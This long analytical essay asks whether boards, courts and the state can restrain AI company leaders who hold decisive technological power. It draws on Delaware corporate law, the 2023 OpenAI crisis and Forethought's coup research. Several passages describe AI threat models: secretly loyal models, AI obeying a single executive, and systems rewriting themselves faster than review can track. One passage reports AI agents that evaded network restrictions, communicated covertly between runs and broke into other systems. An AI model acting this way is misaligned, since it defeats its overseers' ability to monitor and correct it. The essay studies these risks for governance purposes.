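# Whether corporate governance can restrain leaders who hold decisive technological power

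## How company leaders are held to account, and what decisive power would change

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who directs a company and who can remove them. In the United States, it consists mostly of a founding document, a board of directors, shareholder votes and lawsuits. It binds a company's leaders because courts enforce it and the state enforces court orders. It is much less clear whether it would still bind leaders who controlled a technology powerful enough to let them disregard the courts. For example, if the board of the company with the world's most capable AI voted to dismiss the chief executive, the chief executive might refuse to leave.

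Under present law, if an officer's removal is disputed, any director or shareholder can go to the Court of Chancery, the business court of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, a judge can rule on whether the removal was valid and who now holds the office. The judge can also punish an officer who disobeys for contempt of court. The same provision caps the penalty on a disobedient company at $5,000, so only the threat to the individual is a serious deterrent. Banks will also stop accepting the old chief executive's signature, and the police can step in as a last resort. Executives almost never let a dispute get that far, because they know they would lose.

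The case gets hard if the chief executive has good reason to think it would end differently. Lawyers would then have to ask separately whether anyone has the legal right to stop the leaders and whether the leaders would have to obey, which they can usually treat as one question.

### From the charter to the chief executive

Founders create an American company by filing a charter with a state. The charter gives the company's purpose (usually any lawful business) and sets the voting rights of its shares. Founders can choose the state, and state laws differ. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI, operates under Texas law, which is more favorable to managers in some respects.

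Shareholders choose a company's board but do not run its business. According to Open Casebook, a law-school text, day-to-day authority belongs to the board alone. The rule comes from the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, and other states have equivalents. Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all of them without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Once an election is 30 days overdue, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one.

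Directors in turn appoint the officers, including the chief executive, and can dismiss them. So the chief executive normally answers to the board, and the board answers to the shareholders. But a company can greatly weaken this accountability. Fortune (2026) observed that under SpaceX's rules, effectively no one but Musk can fire him.

### What directors and officers owe

Between elections, the main legal constraint is fiduciary duty, the duty of directors and officers to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide on the state's website, describes both duties. Loyalty forbids self-dealing and breaking the law for profit. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, but judges intervene only for gross negligence, and a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

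Judges apply these duties with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest, took due care and acted in good faith. Hiring and firing executives is a business judgment, so a dismissed chief executive will not succeed by arguing that the board made a mistake, but might by arguing that the vote was invalid.

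The duties are hard to enforce because the injured party is the company, and the people who decide whether it sues are often the ones who injured it. The law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, and any damages go to the company. How easily shareholders can bring one depends on the state and the company's bylaws. SpaceX's bylaws reserve derivative suits for holders of at least 3% of the stock, a stake that Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* values at roughly $37 billion.

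The duty of oversight is the fiduciary law most relevant to a chief executive who is slipping out of the board's control. Lawyers call it *Caremark*, after the 1996 Delaware case that established it. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post on self-improving AI, traces how the duty grew. Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court placed the duty under loyalty, so a charter cannot excuse directors from it. A 2019 ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, added that directors must have a board-level system for any risk "mission-critical" to the business. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe the duty, within their own areas.

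Judges have let some oversight suits about physical danger go ahead. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) describe two in their opinion piece *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*. In *Marchand*, Blue Bell's directors had set up no system for monitoring food safety before people died of listeria from its ice cream. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and its directors settled the suit for $237.5 million.

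No court has applied the "mission-critical" standard to AI, though it would be a small extension from aircraft. The Stanford post argues that the safety and controllability of a self-improving system could plausibly count as "mission-critical", but acknowledges that Delaware judges have not automatically extended the idea to software. Shareholders must also show that directors knowingly failed to act, which is hard to do. Those who sued the board of the software company SolarWinds after a huge cyberattack lost because they could not show this.

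An oversight suit holds directors liable years later for failing to monitor the company, so it does little to stop an executive who is defying the board now. The Court of Chancery can remove a director for disloyalty, but only after an earlier conviction or judgment, and only if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The duty of oversight does give directors a personal reason to insist on being kept informed, and a board that knows what its company's AI can do is better able to act before anyone becomes hard to remove.

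### Votes without ownership, purposes besides profit

By default, each share carries one vote, but a company's charter can change that. Many technology companies issue supervoting shares, which carry voting power greater than their economic stake and usually belong to the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

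A founder who holds most of the votes can quickly reverse their own dismissal. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can act by written consent, without a meeting or notice, unless the charter forbids it. The founder can remove the whole board in a morning and install a new one to reverse the decision. A judge reviewing these steps would find that they followed the rules. The main protection is a charter that lets a separate class of shares elect some of the directors, because then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's charter does this for a majority of its board.

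A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic now takes this form, as does OpenAI's commercial arm. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors have no enforceable duty to the public that is supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. In a listed company, shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock can bring the case. At a trillion-dollar company that is 0.0002% of the stock, far below SpaceX's 3% threshold.

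### The right to stop and the power to enforce

All the rules described so far concern who has the right to vote, dismiss or sue. A right to stop a company's leaders can fail in several ways, most of which have nothing to do with advanced technology.

When a founder controls the votes and can be removed only with those votes, no one else in the company has the right to dismiss the founder. The state could still enforce a court order for dismissal, but no one inside the company is entitled to seek one. Prosecutors and regulators still have their own legal powers over the founder.

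Sometimes a board uses its right to remove a leader and then gives way. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) uses OpenAI's current arrangements to distinguish between having the legal right to intervene and actually intervening, a distinction that also fits the events of 2023. The readiness of employees and investors to leave was enough to bring Altman back, without decisive technological power or help from a court.

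Advanced AI makes the remaining possibility worth studying. In this case, the board has the right to act, stands firm and has a court's backing, but the order still has no effect because the leaders control something the enforcers cannot overcome.

### Three grades of decisive capability

A decisive capability is a technology that would let whoever controls it ignore, evade or defeat those who normally enforce the law against them. The term covers such different situations that arguments about it easily go wrong, so it helps to name them separately.

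*Dependence*, the mildest case, arises when the state relies on the company for something it cannot quickly replace. If the tax office, the hospitals and part of the air defence system all ran on one company's models, judges could still issue orders and police could still carry them out. But officials would hesitate, because shutting the company down, or jailing the one person who seems able to keep it running, would also hurt the state. The leader could therefore avoid punishment without hiding or fighting. Dependence could build up through ordinary contracts, one agency at a time, without anyone planning it.

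*Evasion* occurs when the authorities try to enforce an order but fail because the company has moved too quickly or beyond their reach. The company may have copied its model to servers abroad before the hearing, or the system described in the order may no longer exist by the time the judge signs it. The Stanford post describes a technology that could make this easier, AI that keeps rewriting itself and may end up "evolving faster than any review process can track". Unless engineers build in records that nobody can alter, each round of changes can erase the trail from a result to the person responsible for it. The post is mainly about machines escaping their overseers, but a chief executive who wanted to avoid accountability could choose the same design on purpose and offer the plausible excuse that thorough monitoring is expensive.

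*Superior force* means that the company could defeat the police or the army if they tried to enforce the order, perhaps with cyberattacks that blinded them or with its own autonomous weapons. No AI company has anything like this, and people disagree about whether one ever could. Writers on AI risk call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

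A board's chances differ greatly between dependence, evasion and superior force. An official with enough nerve can still enforce the order despite dependence and accept the consequences. Better technical monitoring might counter evasion, as might controls on chips and data centres, which are harder to move than software. Nothing in company law would help against superior force, except what it had done beforehand to prevent that situation.

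The definition also does not distinguish the company from its leaders. Legally the AI belongs to the corporation, and the board decides what happens to it, so if the board keeps practical control of a decisive technology, that technology increases the board's power and not that of a chief executive it has dismissed. To turn the technology against the board, the chief executive would need the engineers, or AI systems acting in their place, to keep taking orders from someone who no longer holds the job. The first contest would take place within the company, over passwords and employees' loyalty, before any court or army became involved.

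### Why the question is live

SpaceX, which had already merged with xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic broke that record in November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. Both companies were valued above $1 trillion at their debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Musk kept voting control of SpaceX, and Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, although an independent trust appoints most of Anthropic's board. At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

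This settles who would be in charge if a decisive capability arrived, but it does not amount to such a capability, and a high share price does not give a company military force. Companies themselves make the most consequential decisions about AI, such as what to train, how to test it and who gets access. This point is central to the argument in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, that corporate law already works as AI law. According to the slides, company law also allocates authority over these decisions without directing how that authority should be used.

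There are roughly four views on whether a chief executive who refuses to leave can be removed. The most pessimistic is that leaders with a decisive capability can escape their company's governance, because a board's decision takes effect only if other people carry it out, and such leaders could ignore or defeat those people. An opposing view is that the state keeps final authority, because it alone may lawfully use force in its territory and can in fact prevail there, even over a trillion-dollar company. A third view is that leaders depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, and that a chief executive whose engineers, suppliers and bankers did so would have very little left to command. A fourth is that rules can restrain such leaders if the founders, investors and governments who write them do so early and give real control over the technology to people whom the chief executive cannot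 dismiss.

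## The view that leaders can outgrow their company's governance

Written out in steps, the argument for the most pessimistic of the four views runs as follows.

1. A company's rules restrain its leaders only if someone can enforce the rules against them.
2. In the end, that enforcement comes from the state.
3. A decisive capability would let whoever commands it ignore, evade or defeat the state's enforcement.
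4. A company's leader could come to command a decisive capability personally.
5. So the company's rules would restrain that leader only for as long as the leader chose to follow them.

### Testing the steps

The conclusion follows only if "enforcement" means the same thing throughout the argument. If it means court orders backed by police, it comes from the state, but other things also restrain a chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's employees and investors reversed a board decision without going to court, and they could have used the same pressure against Altman. If enforcement instead covers anything strong enough to deter defiance, including a walkout, the state is only one source of it. A pessimist can repair the argument by adding that the technology would also free the leader from needing employees, suppliers and investors, but that is a much bigger claim than saying it would let the leader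 resist the police.

The argument also proves less if the technology only weakens enforcement. A leader on whom the state depends must still guess how much the state will tolerate. That uncertainty is a restraint, though the board doesn't control it. The conclusion as written holds only for a leader who could reliably evade or defeat enforcement, and even then it applies only to the company's own rules. Rival companies and foreign governments could still restrain that leader.

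The premise about the state is also weaker than it looks because a state able to enforce the law may decide not to. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, argues that state authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". Its main example is American export controls on advanced chips, which showed that Washington can restrict who gets the computing power to build frontier AI. But the next administration declined to enforce one of the main rules and moved to rescind it, while keeping other chip controls. A chief executive with friends in government might escape a court order in the same way, without any special technology.

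A decisive capability can by definition defeat enforcement, so the view depends almost entirely on the claim that a leader could personally command one. That claim predicts both that a private company will acquire technology this powerful before the state steps in and that the chief executive will control it even against the company that owns it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control of an AI system from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A board that votes out a chief executive exercises institutional control, but the vote achieves nothing if the chief executive has technical control.

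### From the board's vote to the officers at the door

Several groups of people must act in turn to dismiss a defiant chief executive, and control of the technology matters much more at some of these steps than at others.

The process begins with a resolution, and directors need to know that something is wrong before they pass one. Fairly ordinary AI may already help the chief executive by leaving them less informed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models a chief executive who can ask an AI for private advice instead of asking the directors, and who therefore has less reason to share information with them. In the model, companies respond by making their boards less independent so that the executive will share more, but these boards monitor less and dismiss executives less often. Giving the directors their own AI helps but does not restore monitoring to an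 efficient level. The result is theoretical and concerns mild entrenchment, but it does not depend on the executive having anything like a decisive capability.

Directors who rely on AI to prepare their papers may also be steered by it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, cites a trial in which people took advice from AI agents that had covert instructions to favour one option, and chose that option 86% of the time. A board briefed by a system the chief executive controls might never reach the vote.

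After the directors vote, outsiders such as banks and cloud providers still have to recognise the result. A bank that receives rival instructions will often freeze the account until a court rules. AI changes little about this, except that a leader who expects to win quickly may not care about a few weeks without a bank. Cloud providers matter more, because an AI company that rents its computers can lose access to its own models if the provider sides with the board. These rental agreements can be large. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If a company owns its data centres, no cloud provider can cut off its access, so control of the machines depends on its own staff.

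Staff recognition is the link that AI is changing fastest. Engineers can refuse a dismissed chief executive's instructions, but Pistillo and colleagues describe how much of engineers' work AI already does. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. By the company's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company also reports that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a human, which gives managers a strong commercial reason to remove more humans from the process.

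People still make the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. But the people Pistillo and colleagues list as holding those powers are senior: chief scientists, safety officers and committees, and chief executives. If automation continues from the bottom up, the executives and a few colleagues will be the last people operating the system, and fewer employees will be able to help a board enforce a dismissal.

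If the chief executive still refuses to leave, the dispute goes to the Court of Chancery under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law. These cases move quickly, and judges often order the company to do nothing out of the ordinary until they rule. Control of the technology doesn't change what the judge can decide, but it may make the decision matter less by the time it comes. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months, so the system would be noticeably stronger by the end of even a two-month case. The ruling would also settle only who holds the office, and someone would still have to get the passwords back.

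The court can next hold the leaders in contempt. The threat of personal fines and jail works on people who expect the court to still have power over them next year. Leaders who believed they were months from a capability that would put them beyond any court's power might accept contempt to gain time, and if they were wrong they would go to jail. Dependence on the company, by contrast, weakens the resolve of the judge and the prosecutor.

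The last way to enforce a board's decision is to send police to remove the leader, who could defeat them outright only with superior force. Even Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which makes much of the case against trusting company boards, accepts that a government starts with far greater hard power than any company. However, arresting the leader does not shut down the company's AI system. If the system kept following the leader's instructions, or accepted shutdown orders only from the leader, the board would not regain control of the company even after a successful arrest.

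### Whom the AI obeys

Forethought is a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its note is about who should run the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whoever builds it must decide what the AI will be loyal to. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the AI's rules. In a private company, Forethought expects the AI to follow either the chief executive or the company's governance. If it follows the chief executive, autocracy is likely. If it follows the governance, autocracy is still a danger, because the chief executive could outwit the directors and largest shareholders, collude with them, "or simply start ignoring their demands post-AGI".

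Forethought distrusts corporate governance here because it was neither designed nor tested for governing political power. It adds that even if the board kept control, world-shaping power would rest with the company's largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers a project led by several democratic governments. It calls the note closer to work in progress than its usual publications, describes the implications as weakly held, and considers them only for a world in which the first AGI project grows into something like a world government. The note also gives no argument for its line about ignoring the board, and does not explain why an AI built to follow the company's governance would go along with someone defying it.

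*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an earlier work from the same institute, Forethought, provides much of the explanation. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss how people could seize control of states, considering heads of state and generals as well as AI executives. They start from the premise that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. They then name three ways in which AI much more capable than that of early 2025 could remove this protection.

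- *Singular loyalty*: an institution replaces its people with AI systems that openly answer to its leader alone.
- *Secret loyalty*: AI systems appear to serve their official users while working for someone else.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, so that nobody else can match or even assess what they can do.

All three matter inside a company long before anyone threatens a government. The paper illustrates singular loyalty with a developer that builds an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers object that this would hurt productivity, and they get their way. Nobody in the story is planning to seize power, but the company ends up with a workforce that will carry out any legal instruction. A chief executive could start defying the board by giving such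 instructions, because breaking a company's internal rules is usually not a crime.

Secret loyalty is the more troubling case for a board because the company would own a system without controlling it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the standard definition, under which a model is secretly loyal if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular person's or group's interests and has not disclosed this. Even if directors dismissed a chief executive, changed every password and appointed a successor, the company's AI might still advance the dismissed executive's interests.

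There is early evidence that AI models can be given secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train simple ones into openly available models, and that these go undetected by auditors who can only question the model from outside. The paper also reports that one widely used commercial model systematically looked up a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can lean towards one person without its users being told, though it is far from scheming on that person's behalf.

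Company executives are better placed than anyone else to try to escape their company's governance. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Davidson similarly said in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that in practice there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies.

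But Davidson also thinks a company leader faces a harder technical problem than a president does. A president can openly demand obedient AI and claim the legal right to it, while a chief executive would have to hide the AI's loyalty from employees, auditors and customers. It would have to stay hidden, because someone might invent a better test years later and run it on an old copy of the model. Davidson guesses that for much of the period of rapid AI progress, a chief executive who assessed such a plan honestly would conclude that they might get caught. Fear of exposure is a restraint, and it comes partly from governance, because someone has to employ the auditors who could discover the loyalty.

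This may be why the coup report does not dismiss boards. It recommends that AI companies have strong, independent boards with oversight authority, as well as security that holds even against senior executives. The report accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that some are hard for one person to remove and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

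### Boards that act too late

A board can also lose by acting too late, even if its engineers stay loyal. Shortly after OpenAI's board crisis, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita raised this problem in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). The article draws five lessons from the episode and adds what its abstract calls "one dire warning".

The warning rests on a standard idea in the economics of contracts. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the parties agree on who will decide when something unforeseen comes up. Economists call that authority a residual right of control, and corporate governance is largely a way of assigning it. The board's power to halt a dangerous project is an example. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review of the article for Jotwell, Tallarita thinks this arrangement may fail for AI because a company will struggle to turn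 off an uncontrollable system, whoever has the right to give the order. Board Agenda reports the article's conclusion that by then it is too late for even a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

Tallarita worries about a machine that obeys nobody. The same reasoning applies to a machine that obeys the wrong person, because in both cases the directors have the right to decide but can no longer control the machine. Unlike the machine, though, a rogue executive can be threatened, bargained with or arrested.

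An incident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests how easily a board could miss its chance to act. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount it, AI agents in the company's internal training and testing got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI contained the incident, but engineers working beside the system had taken about two months to understand the signs. A board that meets every few weeks and hears what management tells it would probably take longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop AI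 "a claim, not a fact", and would therefore give it little credit.

Tallarita identified another way for leaders to outgrow a board, one that needs no advanced technology. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team. Gatti reports that Tallarita described this as close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The non-profit board would have kept all its legal powers over OpenAI, but the company's knowledge would have moved to Microsoft, where those powers did not apply.

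Tallarita proposes that governments take over the job, with legal controls as strict as those on nuclear proliferation or biological hazards. Good corporate governance "can help in the transitional phase", so boards have a real but temporary role. They can restrain leaders while a company can still switch the technology off, and they need to settle who has the authority to do so before that period ends.

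### What insiders have said

People who built these companies worried about one person's control almost from the start. In a November 2015 email about plans for OpenAI, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The email appears in OpenAI (2024), a collection of documents that the company published during its legal fight with Musk. The proposal relied on the board to control releases, so it would not restrain a company that kept its strongest system for internal use.

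By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise money for computing, but were arguing over who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. On September 20, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. In the message, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records, Sutskever warned Musk that the proposed structure offered a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

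Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control the final AGI. They replied that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control meant to him, and that he might well keep it despite his current intentions. They called it a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They were about to sign the papers, yet they had reached the same conclusion as the pessimists. They also had questions for Altman, including why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

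In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also addressed the most obvious reply to the pessimists, that researchers can leave. Musk had called this their greatest power, but they argued that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Musk broke off the discussions the same day, and OpenAI did not accept his terms.

The email is limited evidence because its writers were bargaining and guessing about a technology that did not exist. Their forecast about leaving had not come true by 2023, when the threat of mass departures decided who ran OpenAI. Still, they correctly saw the weakness in relying on a promise of good behaviour, even from someone they wanted to work with, and asked for a structure that would not depend on one.

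Altman has voiced a broader version of the worry, that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he said this in a podcast interview in August. He added that people afraid of AI escaping human control could bring this about by deciding to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a dig at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who favours stronger regulation. Altman has commercial reasons to make these remarks, and he runs one of the companies in question. They are better evidence that industry leaders think such concentration is possible than that a board would be unable to prevent it.

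### Does the argument need a runaway lead and obedient AI?

A sceptic can object that this view assumes the company will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and that its AI will do what the leader wants. Neither has happened, and it would be surprising if both did.

The objection about speed is fair to raise against Forethought's note, because the note relies on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less. The note says the leading project's power would depend on how fast, how long and how concentrated the explosion was, all of which are unknown. The coup report claims to need weaker assumptions. It argues that executives could be dangerous even with several companies at a similar level, although it accepts that a single leader would make the risk much higher.

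Some recent evidence supports the pessimists. Pistillo and colleagues quote frontier developers as expecting an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. The same companies expect AI to be developing its successors without people between 2027 and 2028. These companies gain by sounding powerful, but the independent evaluator METR has also found that, with AI's help, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Wheatley describes Chinese companies keeping pace with Anthropic and OpenAI while giving their models away, and reports Altman's admission that AI is affecting the economy more slowly than he expected.

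The size of the technological lead a company needs depends on what its leader wants to do. To defeat an army, the company would need an enormous lead, and the government would have to fail to notice it or fail to buy something comparable from a rival. To act before a court order could stop it, the company would need only to move faster than the people supervising it. It would need no technical lead to make officials hesitate, as long as the state could not wait the time it would take to replace the company's systems. The objection about speed is therefore stronger against the claim that a leader could be wholly free of restraint than against the claim that a leader could become very hard to remove.

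This view assumes that the AI would obey the leader, but no company knows how to make its AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A chief executive who planned to use AI against the board would therefore be relying on a system that might pursue different goals.

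Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that there was reason for hope because an executive who built a secretly loyal AI would have proved that AI can hide its loyalties. The executive should then wonder whether the AI was hiding some from them too. Filan thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of disaster ought to deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced. He argued that a company that had already released the model would have accepted its risks, and that training it to serve the boss need not make them much worse. But he granted that anyone planning a takeover would also want to spread the system faster and more widely than was prudent, and that a leader who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do so.

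Disobedient AI would not help the board. If it ignored the chief executive, it would presumably ignore the directors too, and the company would be in the situation Tallarita described. The coup report adds that a leader who wrongly believed the AI was loyal might still use it to seize power, then lose that power to the AI. Misalignment is therefore a good objection to the claim that the leader would end up free, but not to the claim that the company's rules would stop working.

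None of this gives a reliable probability. Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10% and called the number "very made up". He imagined a couple of uncertain steps, each about 40% likely, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. The figure also covers coups by presidents, so it does not estimate the chance that a chief executive defies a board, which could happen without a coup and much more often.

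The argument would fail if the company's AI reliably obeyed someone other than the chief executive. If the AI took its final instructions from the board, or refused to help anyone get around the company's safeguards, a more capable system would make the chief executive easier to remove. Forethought's coup report recommends training AI to refuse in this way, but the people who do the training answer, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive.

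## The view that the state keeps the last word

People who think the state keeps the last word start from the fact that an AI, whoever it obeys, runs on machines in some state's territory. A utility can cut power to the data centre, and regulators can pressure the banks that hold the company's money. Police can arrest its staff, and if the company moves abroad, it comes under another country's police. A court can revoke the charter that makes it a legal person. People who hold this view agree with the pessimists that company rules depend on the state, but don't think a company could ever escape state control.

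### Hobbes and Weber on enforcement

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people reliably keep their agreements only when they fear punishment for breaking them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He added that the punishing power must be great enough, which depends on the opponent. Hobbes thought a power was sufficient if the opponent's advantage was not obvious enough to tempt it to challenge that power. By this standard, a state must look strong enough to deter a company's leaders from challenging it, even if it is not certain to win.

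Hobbes applied this to companies too. In a later chapter of the book, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*, he wrote that the sovereign limits what a corporation's leaders may do, through the letters that create it and through the general law. A company of merchants may sue a member who owes it money, but only the commonwealth may seize the member's goods or imprison the member, since otherwise the company would be judging its own case. A corporation that commits a crime can lose its founding letters, which Hobbes considered capital punishment for a corporation. Delaware's attorney general can still ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers.

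Jessen points out in *The State of the Company* that Hobbes drew on ideas about corporations to describe the state itself, so he had to explain why the corporations inside it were subordinate. In his chapter on how states die, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*, Hobbes compared a great number of corporations to worms in a man's entrails.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims to be the only rightful source of physical force in its territory. Under this definition, anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits, whether a security guard or the East India Company, which kept an army under a royal charter. Weber also described how monarchs brought modern states to this position by taking the means of war and administration from their private owners. It is natural to expect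 a state to do the same to a company that acquires comparable means.

Weber's definition cannot prove that the state would win. If a company defeated the police and the army, the definition would still hold, and the territory would no longer have a state.

### Why a state would not tolerate a rival

*Anthropic and Alignment*, a 2026 Stratechery essay by the technology business writer Ben Thompson, applies this argument to the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson holds that laws bind only to the extent that they are enforced. He also takes literally Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, he argues, a company that controls it and dictates terms to the military is building power that could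 rival the state's, which he thinks the United States cannot tolerate. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson also believes that elected leaders ought to control the military, but he keeps that argument separate from his main claim, which is about what people with guns will tolerate.

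Refusing a contract is much less serious than defying a court, and Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the US military. His comparison of Iran and North Korea is a bigger problem for his view. He writes that the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. A state therefore has every reason to stop a company before it gets something comparable, but is much less able to do so afterwards. Thompson's argument gives reason to expect that the state will try to act early, but it does not show that the state will succeed.

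Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government takeover of AGI development in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government AGI project to follow by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. He imagined an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect the army to seize the laboratories.

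He agrees with much of the pessimists' view. He thinks it quite plausible that, if private companies were left to develop superintelligence, individual chief executives could overthrow the US government. They would not even need their employees, most of whom AI would have replaced. He has no faith in boards either, and writes that AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". But he is confident that the state would step in before a coup.

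By December 2026 Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed. The leading companies were still separate, and two of them had sold shares to the public that year. But the government had gained a say over which models they release, through a nominally voluntary testing programme that the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes as a de facto preapproval regime. This looks more like the forecast in *Soft Nationalization*, which expects government control to tighten gradually and calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It is also hard to say what would count against Aschenbrenner's forecast if a set of defence contracts would count as the project.

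Forethought has doubts about company boards, but it gives this view some support. In its note, it judges an AGI project run by a private company less likely to end up as a world government than one run by a single government or several. The company's home government can monitor the project and, once the company is clearly becoming too powerful, take it over by force or threaten to. This is only a comparison, however, and Forethought does not call the outcome unlikely.

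### The legal tools

The American government has several legal powers it could use to stop an AI company. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that these powers do not amount to a full licensing system for advanced AI. But stopping one company is a smaller task than licensing the industry, and some of the powers are well suited to it.

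*Export controls* are the state's fastest tool. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without writing a new regulation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes how such a letter led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models worldwide within hours, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

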